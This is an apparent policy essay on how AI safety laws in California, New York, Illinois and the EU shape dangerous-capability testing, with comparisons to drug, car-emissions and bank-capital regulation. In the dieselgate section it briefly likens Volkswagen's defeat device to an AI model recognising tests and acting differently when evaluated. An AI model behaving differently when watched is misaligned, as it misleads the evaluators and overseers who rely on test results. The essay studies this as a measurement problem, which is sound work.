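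The statistic comes from *Bench-2-CoP*, which in 2025 examined six benchmarks containing 194,955 questions. The largest, MMLU, supplied 59 per cent of them and consists mainly of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The others covered social bias, common sense, common misconceptions, difficult reasoning and expert knowledge. The researchers compared three AI models with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, then used the most accurate model to sort the full set into the categories in the EU's code of practice. It found 31 questions on cyberattacks and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

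The researchers chose five of the six benchmarks from those that large developers commonly report. Their longer list included tests from SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic used, but the final six did not include those tests, METR's software tasks or the British institute's cyber ranges. The finding therefore shows that general benchmarks can't replace dangerous-capability evaluations, not that nobody tests for loss of control. Caban's wording makes it sound broader than it is.

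The finding is also weak evidence about the effect of policy, because five of the six benchmarks are older than Anthropic's first policy. The exception, *Humanity's Last Exam*, had two questions on cyberattacks and none on weapons of mass destruction, but its purpose was to test expert knowledge. To find out whether policy has broadened the tests, researchers would have to compare the dangerous-capability evaluations that developers ran before and after they adopted their policies.

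### The missing comparison

Testing has advanced since 2023, with a large laboratory trial, cyber ranges and much longer software tasks. But models also became far more capable, so researchers needed harder tests whatever the policies required. Developers have commercial reasons to measure skills such as programming, too. Some of this progress would have happened without any commitments, but nobody knows how much.

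Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and AI research but not for cyberattacks, which it listed as needing more study. Yet the tests work best in cybersecurity. This suggests that how well a test works depends more on whether an attack can be imitated safely and cheaply than on whether a company has set a threshold. The comparison is far from perfect, because OpenAI did have a threshold for cyberattacks.

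A better study would follow similar companies as rules took effect for some and not others. Researchers would need a measure of test quality that doesn't depend on the companies' judgement, such as the share of deliberately hidden skills that each company's evaluators find. Suppose this share rose from 40 to 60 per cent at companies under a new rule, and from 40 to 55 per cent at comparable companies without one. The rule would then have added about 5 percentage points, although a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested 20.

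Companies that adopt a policy voluntarily probably already care more about testing, so a legal requirement would allow a fairer comparison. But laws such as SB 53 apply to the largest developers all at once, leaving few similar companies to compare them with. Records of individual decisions could help. For example, Active Site's funders could disclose whether they would have paid for the trial if no company had needed to know whether its model had crossed a threshold.

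Researchers could also test Karnofsky's claim about pressure by having independent evaluators review Anthropic's evidence on its models from before and after February 2026, without seeing the company's conclusions. If the old commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement, the company should have understated the danger more often before the change than after. The evaluators would have to apply the same threshold to both periods, because Anthropic changed its thresholds along with the policy. METR's new access might make this review possible if it extends to the older records.

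## Whether rules have fixed weak tests in place

A rule could also hold testing back by keeping a weak test in use after a better one exists. The most direct way to do this would be to write the test into law. So far, neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the three American state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) requires a named test of dangerous capabilities or sets a pass mark. They specify other things, such as which companies are covered and what those companies must publish.

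| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it fixes about testing | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | A duty to evaluate the most capable models by standardised, state-of-the-art methods | EU legislators can change the duty, but the expected methods can change without them |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act | A process for assessing and reducing severe risks | The EU's AI Office can organise a revision without a new law |
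| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A duty to publish a method and follow it | The company can change its method, and the legislature can change the duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in force from January 2027 | A duty to publish a method, closely modelled on California's | The company, the legislature, and a new state office that can make rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed, with the main duties from January 2028 | The Californian duty, plus a yearly audit of compliance | The company can change its method, and the legislature can change the duty |
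| California's SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Certification of AI systems by private bodies | The private bodies, under state supervision |
| California's AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | A register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct | The legislature |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | The companies that signed it |

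By July 2026, the two Californian bills had not made audits compulsory for frontier developers. That month, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described Illinois as the first state to require annual audits. In October, CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits.

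Some of the state laws may not last long enough for anyone to learn how well they work over time. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The laws in New York and California could conflict with the order, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois passed its law despite what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) called strong opposition from the administration.

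### What the state laws leave to companies

A California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch", and the law's text supports that description. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses both the thresholds and the tests.

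A company must comply with the framework it has published. This gives legal force to if-then commitments that used to be voluntary, if the company keeps them in its framework. When a framework promises stricter safeguards for any model that passes a certain test, a company that doesn't apply them to such a model breaks the law.

The company can also change the promise without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It can therefore easily adopt a better test or drop an inconvenient one. A cautious company also has a reason to write a vague framework, because a vague promise is harder to break.

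The law is more specific about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

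The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. A company might therefore argue that a high score on biology questions shows only that its model can repeat textbook information, which the law excludes. That argument would be harder to make about a model that can explain what went wrong in a novice's failed experiment. The exclusion could lead companies to take tests of uplift more seriously than tests of knowledge, but a company could also use it to dismiss a real warning.

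The computing threshold has lasted longer than any test. SB 1047 used 10^26 operations in 2024, SB 53 used the same figure in 2025, and Illinois copied it in 2026. Legislators did improve how developers count, by including computing power spent on later training, such as reinforcement learning, in the newer laws. But a figure can pass from one law to the next while the technology changes, though keeping it isn't necessarily a mistake.

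### What "state of the art" means

The AI Act goes further than the state laws by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. In August 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues) examined the EU and nineteen other places that regulate AI but have no frontier developer. It found no binding duty outside the EU for model developers to evaluate their models.

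Such a clause lets the required test change, but somebody has to decide when a method has become the state of the art. Suppose every large developer tests its models with similar biology questions, and a university shows that a three-month laboratory trial is much more informative. Developers would have to run the trial if "state of the art" means the best method anyone has demonstrated, but they could keep using the questions if it means the best method in general use. Developers run most of the tests they report, so under the second definition they largely decide what the law requires of them.

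The word "standardised" favours the second reading. A new method usually isn't standardised, because other teams have to repeat it and agree on the details first, and by then it may no longer be the best available. A developer could cite either half of the phrase to defend its choice of test.

The clause could also discourage a company from proving that an expensive test works. If Anthropic showed that laboratory trials were far better than its quick tests, a regulator might expect a trial for every later model. Anthropic could avoid that by not running the trial or by calling its results ambiguous. But a company that already ran good trials might welcome a rule that made its rivals pay for them too.

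The code of practice fills in some of the Act's detail. Outside experts drafted it after consulting AI companies and many other groups. The EU's AI Office can organise a revision of the code much more easily than legislators can amend the Act. Companies have an advantage in a revision because they know which methods they use internally and what those methods cost. The AI Office could reduce that advantage by testing models itself or by paying independent researchers to compare methods.

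A regulator would still have to enforce the result. Anton Leicht, whose views Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and points to repeated delays in putting the Act into practice. To penalise a company for a poor test, the regulator would have to show that the method was behind the state of the art, and experts often disagree about what a good method is. The easiest cases to win would be against companies that hadn't tested at all.

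### How soon a named test would have aged

The history of coding tests suggests that legislators were right not to name a specific test. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that human engineers had checked. It became one of the main ways to compare models' programming skills. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026, and the recommended successor lasted only until July.

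Suppose SB 53 had required developers to report their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). OpenAI would have abandoned the test less than two months after the law took effect. If the legislature had then switched to the test's successor, it would have needed another replacement by the summer.

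The problem is even clearer in Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 but the main duties do not begin until January 2028. That gap is about as long as the useful life of SWE-bench Verified, so a test named in the law could have been obsolete before any company had to run it.

The pattern is older than these two tests. In May 2026, Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, noted that AI systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its introduction. They also proposed a mathematical model of how tests lose their value. The usefulness of each question is

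*u* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where *θ* is the difficulty of the question and *c* is the ability of the best AI systems. The function *φ* is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, can't distinguish between them. The remaining term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for example because the answer has appeared in training data.

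The validity of the whole test is a weighted sum of the usefulness of its questions, and the random error in a score is inversely proportional to that sum. If better AI systems halve *φ* for every question and leaks raise *z* from 0 to 0.5, the test has a quarter of its original validity, and the random error in its scores is four times as large. Leaked answers can also raise all scores, which would be a separate error.

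Replacing the questions becomes more expensive over time, because only a few experts can write questions that are hard for the best systems. Esposito and Zhang also argue that private test-makers will invest too little in this work, because others get much of the benefit. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits METR's difficulty in finding and paying people to complete very long tasks.

Coding tests are an imperfect guide to tests of dangerous capabilities. Esposito and Zhang are mainly concerned with telling the best systems apart, whereas a capability threshold requires a test that can tell whether a model is above or below a fixed level of danger. That level doesn't rise just because models improve, so a test of exactly the right difficulty could remain useful for years.

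Anthropic's virology questions were too easy to show that a model had reached the company's threshold. Like the coding tests, they became less useful as models improved.

Leaked answers make a model look better than it is on a coding test, but on a test for dangerous capabilities they could cause a false alarm, which is usually the safer mistake.

### Audits of a company's own method

Audits might make a test harder to replace even if no law names it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers in the state to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor's main finding will be whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. The auditor must also describe any material departures, suggest ways to improve compliance and assess the company's internal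 controls.

None of this requires the auditor to decide whether the company's tests could detect a dangerous model. A company that promises to ask its models 200 easy questions, and always does, can get a clean report. If another company promises a difficult laboratory trial but finishes only half of it, the auditor would have to report the shortfall, even if that half revealed more than all the questions.

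Cooley takes a broader view of the audits, expecting them to involve difficult judgements about model safety and to check whether safeguards work. An ambitious auditor might do this, since the law requires auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But the law gives auditors access to necessary "materials" without mentioning the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a test might have to argue that the model is one of them.

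To protect the auditor's independence, the law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who questioned the tests themselves might not be hired again.

Audits could also lead companies to prefer some tests simply because the results are easy to check. A set of questions produces a date, a score and a comparison with a threshold, which an auditor can check in an afternoon. A laboratory trial is harder to check because it involves many judgements, such as how much training to give the participants and whether to extend the deadline.

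Legal advice may also help keep weak tests in place. The law firm Cooley suggests that developers review their records to keep "consistent model evaluations". Consistency lets developers compare results from year to year, but a company that values it will be slower to switch to a better test. Cooley also warns that an audit report might become evidence in an investigation or lawsuit, and suggests that companies consider which parts of the audit process legal privilege would protect. That risk would give staff who doubted a test a reason not to put their doubts in writing.

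Some of these problems may turn out to be small. An auditor that works for several developers will see which methods are better, and can mention them when suggesting improvements. The law also requires the report to describe how the auditor reached its conclusions, so outsiders may be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The first audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows whether these benefits will outweigh the problems.

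### Copied wording

Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Other states have used it as one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois requires frameworks to cover the same ten subjects as California does, in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common model for state regulation.

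The shared wording lets companies choose their tests, so it hasn't spread a weak test from state to state. But none of these laws requires a company to show that its tests would detect a dangerous capability if the model had one, and that omission has spread with the wording. To add the requirement everywhere, campaigners would have to persuade all three legislatures, or persuade one and hope that the others copied it again.

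A state that copies another state's law can also lose a stricter rule of its own. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed a yearly independent audit among the requirements of New York's law. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It brought the law closer to California's, as the law firm Wiley explained in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Cooley found no audit requirement in it. Four months later, Illinois added an audit requirement to its own version, so a state could still add to the shared template.

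More uniform laws also make it harder to learn which rules work. If New York had kept its audit requirement and California had not, researchers might have compared companies under each law. But the same few companies have to follow all three states' laws, so even Illinois's audit requirement offers little chance of such a comparison.

Some legislators would incorporate other governments' rules by reference. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat certain developers as complying with part of its requirements if they agreed to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. SB 315 requires state officials to designate federal laws or guidance that meet conditions on incident reports, audits and catastrophic risk, and lets developers comply with those instead. References like these can keep several laws up to date at once,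 but they would spread a weak test just as quickly if the rule they refer to contained one.

Scholars disagree about how much European rules will affect AI outside Europe. According to Schwab and colleagues, one side points out that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. The other side replies that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be too expensive. On this view, the code becomes a worldwide standard for the companies that sign it.

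Tests don't fit either account neatly. A company only has to run a test once to report the result in every country, so a test that satisfied the EU could easily become the one whose results everybody sees. But the company could still add a better test with little effort if a regulator asked for one.

Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they examined were in binding law, and that almost none of the official bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found. Their paper is a working draft, but if its findings are right, most countries have not yet passed a rule that could keep a weak test in place.

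### Karnofsky's timetable after two years

In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable in the Carnegie Endowment primer. He offered it as an example of how things might go rather than a firm prediction, but it is still useful for comparing the laws with what a leading supporter of if-then commitments had in mind.

He imagined that in the first year or two, more companies would publish voluntary commitments, along with governments and civil society groups, while those that already had commitments learned which procedures were practical. Companies largely did this by publishing frameworks, running tests and revising their policies, although Anthropic's revisions eventually loosened the link between capabilities and safeguards. Governments mostly passed disclosure laws instead of publishing their own commitments.

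Karnofsky expected that after one to two years there would be more emphasis on outside audits and on formal standards, such as those of the international standards body ISO. Illinois passed its audit requirement on time, 22 months after the primer, but it doesn't apply until 2028. Standards are further behind. SB 53 and SB 315 both require companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but neither law identifies a standard for testing dangerous capabilities.

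Karnofsky thought the practices might be mature enough for formal standards "as soon as two or so years from now", and that policymakers could then turn commitments that had proved practical into regulation. California passed SB 53 only a year after his primer, before any such standard existed. But the law doesn't require a company to adopt any particular if-then commitment, so it isn't the kind of regulation he described.

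The law is much closer to what he recommended for the period before the practices matured, which was to give companies incentives to develop their own commitments. Two years later, it has reached that stage and gone slightly further by requiring companies to keep the commitments they publish. Mandatory thresholds, which Amodei proposed in November 2026, would be the next step.

This timetable is compatible with his later estimate that mature risk management will take decades, if a practice can be good enough for a formal standard long before it is mature. But a standard written that early would contain methods its writers expected to replace, and so could fix a weak test in place.

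### When nobody has to challenge a weak test

Flexible rules can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model on 300 biology questions and add safeguards if the score is above 80 per cent. Suppose also that researchers elsewhere have found that some models scoring 60 per cent are good at coaching novices. The developer's new model scores 70 per cent, so the company publishes a summary and releases the model without the extra safeguards.

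The company has followed its framework, and an auditor in Illinois would confirm this. SB 53 and SB 315 forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely trusted its questions would have a good defence unless a court decided that the outside research had made its trust unreasonable.

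Penalties might not change much either. An earlier text of SB 315, also published by the Illinois General Assembly, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to follow a framework. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. That text also gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

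Outside researchers could still read the company's summary and object to the test, which is what people who favour disclosure mainly hope for. But companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety. They also send state officials their assessments of the risks from internal use, which the laws exempt from public records requests. In Illinois, even officials receive a redacted audit report.

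Incident reports could reveal that a test had missed a danger, but most incidents that count under SB 53 involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European reporting rules that found no duty to report near misses. If a model gave someone effective advice on making a weapon and the police caught the person in time, the developer might not have to report it. Without a report, evaluators would lose one of their few chances to learn from the mistake before anyone died.

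Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. They thought this could avoid both locking in ineffective policies and waiting too long to act. They also wrote that California would need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

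California currently does not require audits, and the audits Illinois requires mainly check whether companies keep their promises. A state could fill the gap by requiring companies to provide evidence that their tests detect what they are supposed to, such as the share of deliberately hidden skills their evaluators find. Companies could still choose their methods, but they would have to publish how often those methods failed.

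### Review dates, expiry clauses and delegated updates

SB 53 and SB 315 require companies to review their frameworks every year, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the same duty under the RAISE Act. A yearly review is frequent enough to catch an outdated test, but the company conducts the review itself and can decide that no change is appropriate.

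California and Illinois also review their own rules, though legislators in both states can ignore the resulting advice. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Its instructions don't mention tests. Illinois's emergency management agency can recommend any change to the law, but its first report isn't due until January 2029.

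California could make its review more useful by asking the department to examine the methods companies use to assess their thresholds. The department could compare the frameworks, report which tests have become outdated, and say what evidence supports the others. Companies would not have to change their tests, but they would find it harder to call a test reasonable after the state had publicly criticised it as outdated.

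An expiry clause is stronger because a rule lapses unless legislators renew it. The framework and audit provisions in SB 53 and SB 315 have no expiry date. Omitting one makes sense for disclosure, since the reporting would also end if the whole law lapsed. A later law that approved particular tests could put an expiry date on each approval rather than on the whole law.

In the earlier five-year example, the weak rule had to provide at least 29 per cent of the good rule's benefit to be worth adopting. If an expiry clause ended the weak rule one year, rather than three, after the good test arrived, any positive benefit would be enough.

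The law would also have to state what happens if a test's approval expires before a replacement is ready. If developers could then release models without a test, they would gain from the delay. If the law instead treated every new model as having failed, developers would have a strong reason to pay for a better test in time, but a slow regulator could delay the release of harmless models.

Legislators can also let another body update the details. New York has gone furthest in doing this. Its new office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and it can issue rules without waiting for the legislature. The office could require better evidence that tests work, or it could approve a weak test and defend it for years. The outcome will depend largely on whether it can hire people who understand the tests well enough to recognize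 a weak one.

SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given developers of certified systems some protection in lawsuits. Private certifiers could change their tests faster than a government office could. They would also compete for customers, and a developer might choose the one with the easiest test. The state could discourage this by withdrawing approval from certifiers whose tests often missed known capabilities, but it would need a way to measure how often that happened.

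Esposito and Zhang recommend a protected pool of questions that experts continually replace, with independent oversight and steady public funding. They want the questions kept secret but the procedures published, so that outsiders can criticise how the experts choose and score questions without the questions being revealed. That could keep biology questions difficult and prevent their answers from leaking, but it would not replace laboratory trials.

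## What happened when other fields regulated with unproven tests

AI laws are too new to show how long a weak test can stay in use once rules depend on it. Regulators of drugs, cars, banks and nuclear plants have dealt with the same problem for decades. Four questions are worth asking about each field: how well the method had been validated when regulators adopted it, whether the rule led to improvements in it, how long people kept using a version they knew was weak, and what made them change.

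All four cases are famous partly because something went badly wrong. They can show how a rule might improve a test or keep a bad one in use, but not how often either happens.

### Drug trials

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States without showing that it worked. A 1938 law required evidence of safety, after a manufacturer dissolved an early antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid and killed more than 100 people. But the law didn't specify which tests to use, and a company that heard nothing from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 60 days could start selling.

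In *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, FDA historian Junod quotes the agency's former chief counsel on the evidence drug companies used to submit. A company doctor would give samples to local physicians, and one might write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

A much better method already existed. In 1948 British researchers published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, in which they randomly assigned patients to a treatment or control group. They could justify withholding the drug from some patients because Britain couldn't afford enough for everyone. American researchers had plenty of it, and their results were less conclusive. Yet in 1951 one expert estimated that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group.

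In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, using "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Such studies were a sound method, but companies seldom used them. The immediate cause of the law was thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market because of her concerns. Thalidomide's failure was one of safety, but the outcry helped to pass a law that also required proof of effectiveness.

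The law didn't define "adequate" or "well-controlled", and according to Junod, the industry didn't fully appreciate how much power those words gave the FDA. For several years companies got little guidance, apart from letters explaining why the agency had rejected their applications. FDA officials were wary of helping to design a trial in case doing so kept them from judging its results neutrally.

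The definition came out of a fight over old drugs. Congress had also told the FDA to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. Thirty expert panels reviewed the evidence for these drugs, which numbered more than 3,400 according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. When the FDA tried to remove some of the drugs that had failed, courts blocked it. The agency responded with rules, in 1969 and 1970, that defined a well-controlled study and stated that uncontrolled studies could not support a claim of effectiveness. A company that wanted a hearing to defend an old drug needed positive results from at least two clinical studies. By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of hearing requests and found none with good enough evidence to justify a hearing. The review eventually removed more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations from sale.

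Trials did get better. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, remembered that the older studies often had no protocol and almost never a statistical plan. Later, researchers came to expect a trial to state its hypothesis, main outcome and method of analysis in advance. In the late 1970s the FDA worked with outside experts and companies on nearly 30 guidelines for testing particular kinds of drug. The law wasn't the only cause, because medical research was growing very fast and statisticians were already pressing for better trials. But companies had known about controlled trials since the 1940s, and many didn't run them until they were required to.

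The old standard was hard to remove completely. The FDA issued a final decision on one group of hormone tablets in May 2026, more than 63 years after the law passed. Five proceedings are still open, and the drugs involved can stay on sale until those end. One reason for such delays is that the original approvals were legal. A Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw describes Lutrexin, a drug whose studies the FDA considered too poorly controlled to support the maker's claims. The FDA had to allow the drug's sale anyway because the 1938 law let the agency consider only safety.

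The FDA also uses proxy tests. In 1987 it approved the first statin because the drug lowered cholesterol, without waiting for proof that patients had fewer heart attacks. Since 1992 it has had explicit authority to approve some drugs on this kind of evidence, but it usually requires the company to confirm the benefit in further studies. An AI regulator could similarly accept results from a set of biology questions for now, on condition that the developer pays for a laboratory trial later.

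### American car exhausts

Supporters of demanding rules often cite the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars in the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s, but carmakers had resisted using it. Equitable Growth (2016), a research organisation, therefore slightly overstates the difficulty when it says no technology existed to meet the standards. It also notes that the law let companies choose how to meet them.

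Carmakers also resisted the deadline for the 1975 emissions standards. The EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) names five manufacturers that applied to suspend the standards, and the deadline slipped. But the emissions law eventually worked. According to the National Academies, new cars and light trucks in 1988 emitted roughly 90 per cent less per mile than vehicles without pollution controls.

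This success is weaker evidence for AI thresholds than it looks, because the Act led to better cars rather than better tests. Engineers could already measure exhaust gases, so a carmaker could check whether a new converter worked. Anthropic's weapons filters resemble those converters more than its capability tests do, because its engineers could check their progress by attacking the filters.

### Europe's laboratory driving cycle

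European regulators had a problem with the test they used to approve new cars. A laboratory ran the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. In 2007 the EU adopted stricter limits on exhaust pollution but kept the old cycle while a replacement was being developed.

The reason was almost exactly Karnofsky's argument for adopting early. Bieńkowska (2016), in *Questions to Elzbieta Bieńkowska, Commissioner for Industry and Entrepreneurship*, told a parliamentary inquiry that waiting for the new test would have significantly delayed progress on soot, the most urgent problem. She had a good case on soot, because the old cycle was enough to force manufacturers to fit particulate filters to all diesel vehicles, and soot emissions fell sharply.

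The same test failed on nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. The limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but in 2016 the average car emitted about 400 on the road. The test probably worked better for soot because a filter traps soot whenever the engine runs, whereas software can turn down the controls on nitrogen oxides when the car leaves the laboratory. Under the same law, the weak test's benefit, *b* in the earlier calculation, was clearly positive for soot and much smaller for nitrogen oxides.

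The law required the European Commission to keep the test under review and to change it if it no longer reflected real driving. In 2011 the Commission's own research centre put portable meters on diesel cars. According to a European Parliament text published by Greens/EFA, one of its political groups, emissions of nitrogen oxides averaged two to four times the limit over whole routes and reached 14 times the limit in some stretches. In 2014 another study found emissions about seven times the latest limit. The replacement tests didn't begin until September 2017. The duty to review the test therefore didn't prevent it from staying in use for six years after officials knew it was inadequate.

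The figures for carbon dioxide show in more detail how a test can deteriorate. The EU set voluntary targets at first, then made them mandatory in 2009. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official results with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, mostly from drivers, fuel cards and company fleets. Across all their sources, new cars emitted about 8 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39 per cent more in 2017. They also estimated yearly averages for the EU, using records from a German website where drivers log their fuel:

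| Year | Official average (g/km) | Estimated road average (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Between 2009 and 2015, average emissions fell by 26 grams per kilometre in official figures, but by only an estimated 8 on the road, less than a third as much. The targets did some good, since road emissions had hardly changed before 2007, but the test greatly overstated their effect.

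Tietge and colleagues found that most of the increase came from manufacturers exploiting loopholes in the test, not from changes in how people drove. For example, laboratories have to set the rollers to imitate air and tyre resistance, and manufacturers submitted lower resistance figures than independent testers measured. The gap tended to jump when a company redesigned a model, which is when it could tune the car to the test. A company that reported realistic figures would have had to spend more than its rivals to meet its targets.

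After 2015 the gap stopped growing. By then manufacturers had met the 2015 target and had little immediate reason to push the figures lower. They may also have run out of loopholes, or worried about the attention the test was getting.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking American emissions standards, and the company admitted that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide contained a "defeat device". According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), the device switched on the full emissions controls when it detected a laboratory test and switched them off on the road. This is similar to evaluation awareness in an AI model, except that Volkswagen installed the device on purpose, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it.

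European authorities were badly placed to catch this. Luxembourg's approval authority told the parliamentary inquiry that it mainly checked reports on paper, according to evidence collected by the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016). The authority had no laboratory, so all the tests took place in the manufacturers' own facilities.

The scandal sped up a reform that was already under way. Governments had voted for the first part of a new road test in May 2015, four months before the news broke. The Commission then proposed to let diesel cars emit up to 128 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road during a transition. Governments raised this to 168, and Bieńkowska said the Commission had accepted weaker figures to secure a quick agreement. The auditors concluded that the road test had cut emissions significantly but could have cut them further with the original figure.

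A new, more realistic laboratory cycle also replaced the old one for carbon dioxide, but the gap between official and road emissions has started to grow again. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, used data from about 8 million cars and found that road emissions from cars without a plug were 18 per cent above the official figure for those registered in 2021 and only slightly more, 19 per cent, for those registered in 2023. For plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, the gap grew from 265 to 401 per cent, mainly because the test assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do.

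The EU corrected this assumption in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. But newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Companies that benefit from an error can oppose correcting it, even when everyone can see how large it is.

The most useful change may be the requirement, in force since 2021, that new cars with engines record how much fuel they use. The EU collects the results, which researchers can use to check whether the official test is accurate. They used to depend on volunteers and fuel cards for this evidence.

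### Bank capital

Banks must hold capital, money of their own that can absorb losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from the main financial centres, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for their trading. The models estimated value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed only 1 per cent of the time. If a bank's ten-day value at risk is $50 million, the model predicts a bigger loss in only one ten-day period in a hundred.

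Large banks were already using value-at-risk models, but the models had a short record and had hardly been tested in a severe crisis. Regulators therefore made banks hold capital of at least three times their average value at risk. Like the safety buffers in AI policies, the multiplier was a margin for errors that nobody could measure precisely.

Regulators also required backtesting. Each day, the bank compared its actual result with the loss its model predicted it would exceed one day in a hundred. A larger loss counted as an exception, and a good model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days. A bank with up to four was in the green zone and kept the normal multiplier. Five to nine exceptions usually raised the multiplier, and ten or more raised it to four.

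This was a check against real outcomes, which dangerous-capability evaluations mostly lack, but it was not very powerful. Assuming that days were independent, a bank whose losses had a 2 per cent chance of exceeding its model's estimate each day, twice the intended rate, would still have a 44 per cent chance of finishing the year in the green zone. A bank with a perfectly accurate model would have an 11 per cent chance of missing it. The test also ignored the size of exceptions, so a loss ten times the estimate counted the same as one just above it.

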